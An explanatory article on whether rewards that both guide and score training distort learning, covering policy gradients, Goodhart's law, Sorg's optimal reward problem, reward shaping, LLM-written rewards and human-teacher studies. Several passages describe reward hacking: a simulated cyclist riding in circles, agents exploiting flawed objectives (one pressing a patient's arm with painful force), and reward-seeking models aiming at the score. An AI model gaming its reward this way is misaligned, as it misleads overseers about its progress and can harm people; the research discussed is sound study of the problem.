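# Whether reward signals that both guide and score training distort learning

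## The two jobs of a training signal

A training signal is information about a learner's performance that changes what the learner does next. In reinforcement learning, a method that developers use to train language models such as ChatGPT, the signal is usually a number called a reward. Developers often use the same number, or a similar one, to check how well the training is going. Teachers and managers do something similar when they use a grade or an appraisal rating both to help people improve and to judge them. This double use is convenient, but it could slow learning, make the number unreliable as a measure, or draw the learner's attention away from the work and toward the number.

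A student might get an essay back with a mark of 62 and the comment "your second argument assumes its conclusion." The student can act on the comment by finding the step that presupposes what it should prove, then either supporting it or cutting it. With only the mark, the student would know roughly how good the essay was but have to guess what to change. The mark is more useful to an examiner, who can average it with other marks, rank it against the class and compare it with a pass mark. The comment is hard to use in these ways because a brilliant essay and a poor one can both contain a circular argument.

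The mark can also guide the student, and the remark can also help score the essay. If a student's ten essays that open with an anecdote average 58 and ten that don't average 66, the student has learnt something about openings from the marks alone. An examiner who had lost the mark could get some idea of the essay's quality from the remark, since it is plainly a criticism.

*Guidance* is the use of a signal to change what the learner does next, and *evaluation* is the use of a signal to measure how good the learner's behaviour is. A *dual-use signal* is used for both. The 62 is a *score*, a single number or grade for a piece of work. The remark is the *content* of the feedback, which is whatever the feedback conveys about the work and how to improve it, apart from any score.

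### Formative and summative

Education has had its own terms for this distinction since 1967, when the philosopher Michael Scriven published an essay on how to evaluate school curricula. In *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972), the German translation of that essay, Scriven calls evaluation *formative* when its results stay with a curriculum's developers and help them improve it. They might ask, for instance, whether the material takes up too much class time. Evaluation is *summative* when it helps school officials decide whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify its cost.

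Scriven was partly answering the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who held that evaluation does more good while a course can still be changed than after it has reached the market. Scriven's counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary-school textbooks from the late 1950s. Getting them out of schools took a negative summative evaluation. Scriven wanted projects to have both kinds of evaluation and advised them to use different people for each where they could, because an evaluator who works inside a team comes to share its aims and loses the independence required for a final verdict.

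The learner in Scriven's essay is, in effect, a team revising its product. Two years later, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied the term "formative" to brief classroom tests that help teachers and students while learning is under way, according to MESHGuides' *From formative evaluation to formative assessment*. Bloom allowed that teachers might grade such tests, but expected them to work much better if teachers kept them separate from grading, a prediction about learning that experiments can test.

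Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, think Bloom's step did damage by leading people to sort the tests themselves into formative and summative. They read Scriven as saying that the difference lies wholly in how a test is used. They borrow an example from the evaluation researcher Robert Stake, in which the cook's tasting of the soup is formative and the guests' tasting is summative. They add a Michelin inspector, whose opinion is a dual-use signal because it is summative for readers of the guide and formative for the chef.

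They also reject the habit of equating comments with formative evaluation and grades with summative evaluation. Comments can be empty or demeaning. In Scriven's view, a single overall grade on an essay can sometimes prompt more improvement than separate marks on a rubric. This seems right, and it complicates any proposal to "separate the two jobs", because one might separate several things. Scriven wanted different people to do the two jobs, while Bloom wanted tests without grades. One could also keep the same person and test but compute two different numbers, or hold the grade back until the student has worked through the comments. Evidence that one of these approaches works is at best weak evidence that another does.

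### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning, in its plain form, is learning from scores alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces it with a thermostat that has to learn when to turn on the heater. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random. Nobody tells it to heat a cold room, but doing so tends to bring more reward, so over many trials it does so more often. The learner's rule for choosing actions (here, heater on or off at a given temperature) is its *policy*.

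For a language model, the policy is the model's probability distribution over outputs. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The trainer gives the model a prompt and samples an output, one of the many texts the model might have produced.
2. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the output.
3. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour, so that well-scored outputs become more likely and badly scored ones less likely.

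A training run may go through thousands or millions of batches of outputs in this way. The adjustment in the last step has a standard form, the policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", because a separate setting, the learning rate, determines the step size. The situation at step $t$ is $s_t$, which for a language model is the prompt plus whatever text the model has written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next word or word fragment, though many implementations treat the whole output as one action. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes that action in that situation. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of the logarithm of that probability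 is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a number for how good the outcome was. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Averaged over many samples, these steps move the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward.

The score enters this formula only as a multiplier, so the same method works with different graders, however they arrive at their scores. In the simplest version, $\Psi_t$ is the total reward. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score of the model's other attempts at the same prompt, so that $\Psi_t$ measures how much better than usual the attempt was.

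Suppose a model writes a batch of essays on one question, the average mark is 55, and one essay gets 62. Then $\Psi$ is 7 for that essay, and the update raises the probability of the whole thing, including the circular second argument, because the same 7 multiplies every word choice in it. If circular arguments really do cost marks, they will turn up more often in the low-scoring essays, and over enough samples the updates against them will outweigh the updates in their favour. Repetition has to do slowly what the remark in the margin did in one line. (Researchers call this difficulty the credit-assignment problem.)

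If every essay in the batch gets 62, the baseline is also 62, every $\Psi$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the batch. An examiner still has a good measurement of the essays. Guidance depends on differences between attempts, while evaluation also depends on the level, so a score can be excellent for one and useless for the other. Work on simulated agents has formalized a related point by treating a single reward as serving two purposes that a designer can separate.

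Scores can come from a *reward model*, which is a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers typically train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that its score predicts which answer people would prefer. Scores can also come from a program that checks for success, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Lambert and others call these verifiable rewards. Developers also prompt ordinary language models to act as judges. One widely used prompt asks the judge for a short explanation and then a verdict on which of two answers is better. If the training run keeps only the verdict, the explanation has no effect on the learner.

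Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and the automatic metrics researchers use to monitor AI systems both score the quality of generated text. They differ mainly in how people use the scores, so it is very easy to use the same signal for both training and evaluation without deciding to.

### Two routes from a score to a model

A policy-gradient update does not require the score to appear in any text the model processes. If the model writes an essay that scores 62, the optimizer uses that score to change the weights, and the slightly changed model writes the next essay.

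A score can also reach a model as text in its context, the material it reads when producing an output. A user might type, "Your last draft scored 62 out of 100. Write a better one." The weights don't change. The next draft differs because the model is responding to different text, and the effect lasts only as long as that text remains in the context. The result depends heavily on whether the model treats 62 as high or low and what it infers about the grader's tastes. The user can also paste in the remark about the second argument along with the score.

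The two routes often occur together. A model being trained to write code may run a set of tests, read in its context that three of ten failed, and edit the code. The trainer may then score the final version with the same tests and update the weights. If the model becomes good at passing tests, an observer can't immediately tell which route was responsible.

The distinction matters most for the worry that learners look at the grade and skip the comment. This may be true or false of a student who receives both, but it has no meaning for a model that learns only from a scalar update (a single number), because the update contains no comment. It becomes meaningful only when somebody also supplies the comment, either in the context or in text that the model trains on. A finding about whether children neglect written remarks on graded work therefore doesn't transfer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

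### Three things "distort" can mean

People who say that a dual-use signal distorts learning may have any of three complaints in mind. They call for different evidence.

One kind of distortion is a failure of guidance, where the learner learns more slowly, or ends up worse, than it would have with a different signal. To show this, an experimenter trains learners on different signals for the same length of time and judges them all by one standard. In the batch of essays that all got 62, for example, the marks were accurate and nobody gamed them, but the model still learnt nothing.

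The score can also stop measuring quality, which is a failure of evaluation. Suppose a grader gives slightly too many marks for length. If the writers don't know this, the bias may hardly matter, since longer essays often do contain more argument. But training on those marks makes long essays more likely, whether or not the extra length is useful, and eventually the marks keep rising while the essays get worse. *Over-optimization* is training past the point where a rising training score still means better work.

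The general principle is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the observation in 1975, about monetary policy. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, the familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination performance in 1997. Hoskin (1996) had used nearly the same words in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*. The law is an adage and doesn't specify how much pressure a measure can withstand before it becomes less reliable, or how quickly that happens.

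Gehrmann uses the law to argue that reward models and evaluation metrics should share methods, but that neither can replace the other. A scorer may track human preferences well on typical outputs but misjudge rare ones or rely on superficial patterns, and training pushes a model towards whatever the scorer overrates. The usual safeguard is a *held-out evaluator*, whose judgments aren't used to train the model. This protects the measurement but doesn't by itself improve the model, which is still training on the flawed score. The protection also weakens if developers use the held-out evaluator to choose between versions of a model, because its judgments then start to guide the process too.

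The remaining complaint is that the learner comes to aim at the score. This is easy to confuse with the score ceasing to measure quality, but either can happen without the other. A model trained with the biased grader may become long-winded without representing the grader in any way, because long essays got higher marks and the updates made them more likely. A student who cares only about marks may still learn a subject very well if the exam is good. To test whether a learner aims at the score, an experimenter can keep the task fixed, change what the learner believes the grader rewards, and see whether its work changes. When an AI model's behaviour shifts in this way, researchers call it reward-seeking.

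## A simulated agent that does better with a different reward

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that training an agent on a reward that measures the designer's goal without error is often a mistake. In small simulated worlds, an agent that learned from a reward that misstated the goal could achieve that goal better than one trained on the accurate reward.

Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, objects that this "confounds these two purposes". Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, make the same objection and call the two roles evaluation and guidance.

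*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the idea as a point about evolution. An animal's evolutionary success depends on how many offspring it leaves, but it receives no ongoing signal of that number. It has hunger, pain and curiosity instead, because these led its ancestors to leave more offspring. A longer treatment, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, notes that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. It concludes that no sharp line separates "intrinsic" rewards such as curiosity from "extrinsic" ones such as food, because the behaviours they reward differ only in how directly they affect reproductive success.

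### The optimal reward problem

A designer can deliberately separate two kinds of reward, as evolution did blindly. The designer's *objective reward*, $R_O$, measures how well the agent is doing. The *guiding reward*, $R$, is the number the agent's learning algorithm receives. In chess, the objective reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Because wins are rare and come late, the guiding reward might add a bonus for capturing the opponent's queen, even though the designer doesn't value the capture in itself.

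The optimal reward problem is to choose the guiding reward that gives the best results by the objective one:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

$M$ is the environment, and $G$ is the agent with its learning algorithm, memory, planning depth and everything else fixed except its reward. $G(R)$ is that agent once the designer has given it the guiding reward $R$. Running it in the environment produces a history $h$, the full record of what it observed and did. The notation $h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle$ means that $h$ is drawn at random, because both the agent and the environment may behave randomly. $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the objective return, which is the objective reward accumulated over the history, for instance by adding it up. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards,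 and $\arg\max$ picks the candidate with the highest average objective return, which is called $R^*$.

The guiding reward affects the result of this formula only by shaping the agent's behaviour. The formula doesn't include how much of that reward the agent collects, so an agent could have a negative total throughout its life and still be the best one available.

### Fish or bait

Sorg's main illustration is a 6-by-6 grid with some barriers. One corner has an endless supply of worms, and another has an endless supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. It can carry one worm at a time and can eat a fish only if it has brought a worm to the fish corner as bait. If it chooses "eat" anywhere else while carrying a worm, it eats the worm.

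The objective reward is 0.04 for eating a worm, 1.0 for eating a fish and 0 at all other times, so a fish is worth 25 worms. An agent can stand in the worm corner and eat one worm per step. Fishing yields more reward only if the round trip takes fewer than 25 steps, which it does in this grid once the agent knows the way.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each situation $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there. After each step, which leads to a new situation $s'$, the agent revises the entry:

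$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each experience moves the entry a tenth of the way towards the new evidence. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later reward counts slightly less. Every entry starts at zero. The agent takes the action with the highest entry nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

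With the objective reward, the first worm raises the entry for "eat" in that situation from 0 to 0.004. This is tiny, but all the other entries are zero, so the next time the agent is in that situation it will usually eat again. To get any reward from a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm, carry it round the barriers and eat in the right corner. The effect of that reward then spreads backwards through the table roughly one step at a time. On later trips, a random action or the values learned from eating a few worms can still stop the agent before it reaches the fish.

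Sorg gave the agent a limited lifetime, the *horizon*, and ran separate experiments with horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For each horizon, a brute-force search tried combinations of three rewards, each between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for everything else. The grid of values allows about 59,000 combinations.

To make the comparison fair, Sorg tested the winner against both the raw objective reward and the objective reward with a constant added. Adding the same constant to all three objective rewards preserves the designer's preferences but changes how willing a beginner is to explore, so Sorg searched for the best constant at each horizon and gave it to the conventional agent.

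Averaged over 200 runs, the agent with the best guiding reward did better than the conventional agent at every horizon. Up to 25,000 steps the difference was small, since both agents mostly ate worms. At a horizon of 26,000, the best guiding reward led the agent to switch to fishing, and the agent's lead rose sharply. The conventional agent didn't switch until the horizon reached 40,000, and from there on the lead stayed at about 450 points. For comparison, eating a worm at every one of 50,000 steps would earn 2,000 points.

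The search chose these values:

- **Up to 12,000 steps**, it gave worms a small positive reward and fish none. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish at all, so in a shorter life the value for fish hardly matters.
- **From there to 25,000**, it made worms very rewarding and fish very costly, the reverse of what the designer wants. The agent has time to discover fishing but too little time left to profit from it, and the penalty stops it from trying.
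- **From 26,000 upwards**, it made fish very rewarding and worms very costly.

In a long life, penalizing the agent for eating worms can help it, even though the designer likes worms. Suppose the guiding reward for eating a worm is −0.5. The first worm lowers the entry for "eat" to −0.05, below every untried action, so the agent tries other actions. One of these is picking up a worm, which is not penalized. The penalty removes the easy habit of eating worms that kept the agent from learning a better one.

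The best values for the guiding reward also depended on the learner. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, carrying a worm to the fish became harder, and the best guiding reward led the agent to keep choosing worms over fish up to longer horizons.

The objective reward measured success exactly, and the agent found no loophole in it. The reward failed only as guidance, because this agent learned from it too slowly in the time available. A language model can likewise learn slowly from a reward model that scores its outputs accurately.

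### Why only a limited agent gains

Two general results explain when the split can help.

If the objective reward is among the candidates, the best guiding reward can't do worse than it. Every candidate faces the same test, which is the objective return of the agent that uses it. The winner is whichever scores highest, and if nothing beats the objective reward, then the objective reward wins. (This holds for the true winner. A search that estimates each candidate from a few noisy runs can pick one that was merely lucky, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that variation between random seeds complicates such comparisons.)

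By definition, an unlimited agent behaves in whatever way earns the highest possible reward, on average, in its environment. If it is given the objective reward, it therefore reaches the highest possible objective return. A different reward might change its behaviour but could not improve that return.

A guiding reward can at most close the performance gap between a limited agent and an unlimited one. Sorg tested this on an agent that had to find a worm in one of three corridors and could look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Changing the reward made no difference at a depth of zero, where the agent always acted at random, or at eight or more, where it could already see as far as the task required and acted optimally. At depths in between, a new reward helped a lot. A bonus for actions the agent hadn't tried recently sometimes helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

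In other experiments the limitation lay in what the agent could see or how it modelled the world. The figures are worms eaten per time step:

| World | Random agent | Objective reward | Best guiding reward found | Stronger reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm visible only from its own square | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Strong wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

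In the world with the hidden worm, the agent with the objective reward did far worse than random. It had no memory of which corridors it had just checked, so it kept going back to the same one. The best guiding reward gave a large bonus for actions the agent hadn't taken lately, which made it move on. In the dark room, the agent couldn't tell two neighbouring squares apart and kept walking in and out of the same door, expecting to come out on the other side. The search there selected a heavy penalty for places where the agent's predictions had been wrong, so the agent went around them.

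These guiding rewards are based on the agent's own weaknesses and hardly at all on the map, which may be why they transferred between environments. Sorg made a single reward by rounding off the values from the dark room and the windy world, and it came within 1% of the best result in both.

### Paying for the search

Finding the Fish-or-Bait rewards required simulating a huge number of complete lifetimes, and the winning reward's score doesn't account for that computation. A designer with that much computing power might have gotten better results by using it for a longer training run or a more sophisticated agent.

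Bratman and colleagues introduced two terms to distinguish these claims. *Weak mitigation* means that some guiding reward makes a limited agent do better than the objective reward would. *Strong mitigation* means that the agent still does better when finding the reward uses up part of its own limited resources. Sorg's results above are all weak mitigation, which can be enough in practice if the designer searches once and reuses the reward many times.

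The agents built to test for strong mitigation have two parts. One part plans and acts using a guiding reward. The other monitors the objective reward and keeps adjusting the guiding reward while the agent runs. Both parts share a processor, so improving the guiding reward leaves less time for planning.

In a small foraging world, the two-part agent did better when the time limit was less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, the conventional agent did better because it could plan far enough ahead to do well without help, and with a planning depth of 11 it acted optimally. The result about unlimited agents predicts this pattern.

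In another experiment, the agents played Othello, a board game with about $10^{28}$ positions, against a fixed opponent. The guiding reward was a learned weight for each square. Learning these weights nearly doubled the time per move at the deepest search setting. When both kinds of agent had the same time per move, the one that learned its reward searched less deeply but still played better.

The approach also had failures in a simulated taxi that had to collect and deliver a passenger. Using one guiding reward for the whole job didn't work well. Changing the reward with the situation, which in effect gave the taxi subgoals, worked well only when the agent started with a correct model of the world. When it had to learn the model too, this version also performed poorly. Bratman and colleagues suspect this was because the part that chose rewards had to learn about an actor that kept changing.

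### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

A bad guiding reward can also do harm. Sorg describes a well-known 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction, and it rode in circles. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal, and at first it received no penalty on the other half.

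Adding rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it safely. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. On each step from $s$ to $s'$ the agent then receives, on top of the objective reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

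The agent gains when it moves to a better situation and pays when it moves back. Over a path of $H$ steps almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the final situation approaches zero as the path gets longer. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't affect where it started. The extra reward therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best, so a cyclist gains nothing by riding in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other form of added reward gives this guarantee in every environment.

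Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner that receives potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials in its table. This kind of shaping therefore gives the learner a set of first guesses about which situations are good.

Sorg argues against always using this safe form, because its guarantee concerns the best policy, which a limited agent may never reach. In Fish-or-Bait with a horizon of 20,000, the useful reward discourages the agent from fishing at all. No potential-based reward would do that to an agent that finished learning. Sorg also compared potential-based rewards with unrestricted guiding rewards in a marble maze full of pits, where the agent planned by sampling possible futures. Unrestricted rewards brought the agent close to optimal play at every planning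 depth tested. Potential-based rewards fell short because they can correct a planned path only according to where it starts and ends, while the agent's errors arose all along the path.

In practice, the safe form may help more with tuning than with learning speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with it than with ordinary shaping. But the potential-based terms were easier to tune because they were much less sensitive to scale.

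### Rewards that programs discover

For a long time, the obstacle was finding a good guiding reward. Sorg developed a method that adjusts the guiding reward by gradient steps while the agent runs, and in 2018 Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the idea to learning "intrinsic" rewards alongside a policy. Since then, language models have come to do much of the search. In Eureka, a 2024 method that many others build on, a language model writes several reward functions as short programs, the system trains an agent on each, and the language model revises the best one based on the training results.

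*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes methods of this kind in a common framework and uses the same formula as Sorg, with "fitness" for the objective return. One run shows how much the guiding reward matters. The language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button, all of them valid code. After the same amount of training, the agent with the best reward pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the agent with the worst never did.

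The same benchmark is sobering about cleverness. Of 30 refinements that its developers tested, only four clearly helped. Two new methods that they assembled from simple choices came first and second over 21 tasks. The runner-up is the more interesting one here. It never saw the benchmark score while searching for a reward, and relied on a vision-language model that watched the agent and rated whether it had completed the task. It still outranked published methods that did search using the score. (The developers had used scores on four of the tasks to design the method, but the ranking held without those tasks.)

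Discovered rewards have also helped language models. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write guiding rewards for a larger one. Each reward was a formula that combined a few simple checks, such as whether the task succeeded and how sensible the early, middle and late steps were. The researchers trained a copy of the larger model on each formula, measured its success rate on tasks they had set aside, and used that rate as the small model's reward. They tested the final model on a third set of tasks that they hadn't used in the search.

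In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, a model trained with success as its only reward completed 76.6% of tasks of familiar kinds and 29.7% of tasks of unfamiliar kinds. A model trained with a discovered reward completed 91.0% and 65.0%, and a version that changed the reward between training stages completed 76.4% of the unfamiliar kinds. Success is a sparse signal in such tasks because a model that fails at step 20 learns nothing about steps 1 to 19.

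In mathematics the gains were much smaller. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the discovered reward raised accuracy from 59.1% to 60.5%. Rewarding correct answers already worked well there. Simply averaging all the checks, including formatting, cut accuracy to 54.9%. The two results fit well with the theory that a separate guiding reward helps more when the objective reward gives the learner less guidance.

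By Bratman's distinction, though, most of this is weak mitigation. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Cheng and colleagues gave three search methods the same budget. The trained proposer led to 79.2% accuracy, GPT-4o as proposer to 77.2% and random search to 76.5%. Training on correct answers alone gave 75.8%, but that model got one ordinary training run, while each search involved 64 short ones. The comparison therefore shows that the trained proposer searches better, but not that searching beats using the same computing power for ordinary training. *RF-Agent* (2026), which explores possible rewards as a branching tree, also acknowledges that retraining an agent for every candidate makes these methods slow and computationally demanding.

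### When the objective is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the designer knows the objective and can compute it. Sorg states this assumption explicitly and gives an example of how it fails. A designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalizes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the hard shoulder because nobody had thought to rule that out. Using separate rewards for guidance and evaluation doesn't help, since the search will favor whichever guiding reward produces the most efficient driving on the shoulder.

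An objective may also be impossible to write as a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit Sorg with separating reward as a definition of the task from reward as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it, and they study the first. They prove that some tasks cannot be expressed with a reward function that depends only on the current step. One example has two situations with two actions in each, and the designer is equally happy with every policy except the one that takes action 2 both times. To make the three acceptable policies equally good, the reward has to make action 2 as good as action 1 in each situation, which makes the unacceptable policy equally good too.

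The split does help here, because the objective in the optimal reward problem no longer has to guide learning. It can be a judgment on the whole history, it can depend on facts the agent never observes, and it doesn't need to arrive step by step in a form that a learning algorithm can use. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this freedom to choose a guiding reward by how well the trained agent does on a separate validation score, so that the agent copes better with conditions outside its training.

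Some systems now automate the objective as well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a program that generates its own measures of success from a description of the system and the task. This saves people the work of defining them, but the resulting agent may excel by a standard that no person chose.

The clearest evidence of the danger comes from the reward-design benchmark. Two of its developers watched the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. Their ratings of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on humanoid robots. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned at least three quarters of the available score, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, one agent scored well for scratching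 a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The humanoids' behavior came from a flaw in the objective, not from the guiding rewards. The developers wrote two policies by hand, with no learning, that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned similar scores for "walking" and "crawling".

This exposes a weakness in the idea of separating the reward that guides training from the reward that scores it. The objective reward is used to choose the guiding reward, much as developers use a held-out evaluator to choose between models. This makes the objective reward a dual-use signal too, and a more powerful search for guiding rewards is more likely to exploit its flaws. Cheng and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping a third set of tasks for the final test. That protects against a reward that happens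 to suit the validation tasks, but all three sets use the same definition of success, so any error in that definition affects all of them.

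## People teaching a simulated robot through one reward channel

Sorg's search tested every guiding reward on the agent that would learn from it. A person who gives rewards directly doesn't test them this way, and may intend a meaning that the learning algorithm can't represent.

In the mid-2000s Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, who worked on social robots at the MIT Media Lab, built a video game to find out what people mean by the rewards they give. In *Sophie's Kitchen* a simulated robot called Sophie has to bake a cake. The kitchen has a shelf, a table, an oven and five baking objects, including a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use them. The player can't give her orders, but can move a slider to send a reward between −1 and 1, and can also attach a reward to a particular object.

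Sophie learns by Q-learning, as Sorg's fishing agent did. The algorithm treats each reward as an evaluation of Sophie's last action and updates the table entry for that action. It ignores which object the player pointed at.

In MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, eighteen people came to the lab to play a game in which they taught a task to Sophie, a simulated robot. The researchers told them they could only give periodic feedback on how Sophie was doing. Seventeen succeeded, and how long they took depended heavily on how they used the feedback slider.

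### Hints and encouragement on a slider meant for verdicts

Many players used rewards to point at what Sophie should do next. The clearest cases are rewards given to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, since Sophie had not yet done anything with it to praise. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, counted these rewards as guidance and found that 15 of the 18 players gave them. That figure doesn't show how often they did so. But for many players, only a small share of object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last dealt with, which suggests that guidance was common.

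Suppose Sophie has just put down a spoon, and the player rewards the bowl to mean "now pick this up". The hint is sensible, but the algorithm responds by raising the stored value of putting down the spoon, which is irrelevant to the hint.

Players also gave far more positive rewards than negative ones. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie must have been doing little right. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, suggested that people may have been using the slider to motivate the robot. But Sophie used rewards only to update a table of action values, so a positive reward meant as encouragement after a mistake would raise the value of that mistake.

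### Adding a second channel

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, then changed the robot to suit its teachers. Players still gave feedback with the mouse, but they could now also right-click an object to draw Sophie's attention to it before the robot acted.

Thomaz tested the change by having an expert and ordinary players train Sophie with and without guidance. The expert trained 20 agents, following a strict protocol meant to show the largest benefit that guidance could bring. The measures included the number of failed attempts and how soon Sophie first succeeded. Guidance helped in both tests. With the expert teaching, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. MacQuarrie (2012) gives this figure in a summary of the 2008 journal article on these studies, but doesn't mention that it comes from the expert's training. Thomaz used one-tailed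 significance tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction and so set a lower bar for significance.

This is good evidence that guidance helps, but weaker evidence that separating the channels does. The right-click gave Sophie new information, so it would probably have learnt faster even if every earlier reward had only judged its past actions. The expert's result makes this likely, because an expert following a protocol has no reason to misuse the slider. For ordinary players, some of the gain may also have come from cleaner feedback, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

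A later experiment comes closer to testing separation alone. Players could direct a reward at Sophie itself, which gave them a way to encourage it. Encouragement doesn't tell the robot which object to use, so this channel adds much less information about the task. MacQuarrie reports that the channel evened out the positive and negative rewards. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues say the same study showed that a dedicated motivation button reduced encouragement through the evaluation channel. They add that this brought the feedback closer to what the algorithm assumed and so improved its performance. MacQuarrie lists only the change in balance as a result, so I put more weight on the shift in people's behaviour than on the gain in learning.

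Sophie's designers could also improve the teaching by making the robot show what it might do next. When Sophie paused to look at an object before acting, players gave less guidance if it had few options and more if it had many.

### Praise in a loop

Misplaced hints and encouragement add errors to the table. A different mismatch can stop an agent from ever finishing its task, even if the person scores each action fairly.

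Suppose Sophie needs only the flour to finish the cake. The player gives 0.5 when Sophie picks it up, −0.2 when Sophie puts it back on the shelf, and 1 when it finishes the cake, which takes one more step. Each number is reasonable as a comment. With a discount of 0.99, picking up the flour and finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 1, or about 1.5. Picking up the flour and putting it back, over and over, is worth

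$$\frac{0.5 - 0.99 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 15.2$$

The numerator is the value of one loop, and the denominator adds up all the later loops, each discounted by two more steps than the one before. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore never bake the cake. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*.

The player could break the loop by scolding Sophie for undoing the step about as strongly as they praise her for doing it. Potential-based shaping builds in this symmetry. A short-sighted agent would also leave the loop, because with a discount factor of 0.5 the loop is worth about 0.53 and finishing is worth 1.0.

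The looping agent also collects far more praise than one that bakes the cake, so anyone who tracked its progress by total praise would think training was going very well.

### Incentives or messages

Whether this happens in practice depends on how people give rewards. Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Joseph Austerweil designed a task to find out. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first reported it. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and must reach a house in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1).

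Someone who rewards correct steps and punishes incorrect ones creates a loop. The dog can walk up twice and right once along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to where it began, earning four rewards and two punishments. Someone who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid this pattern, for instance by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house.

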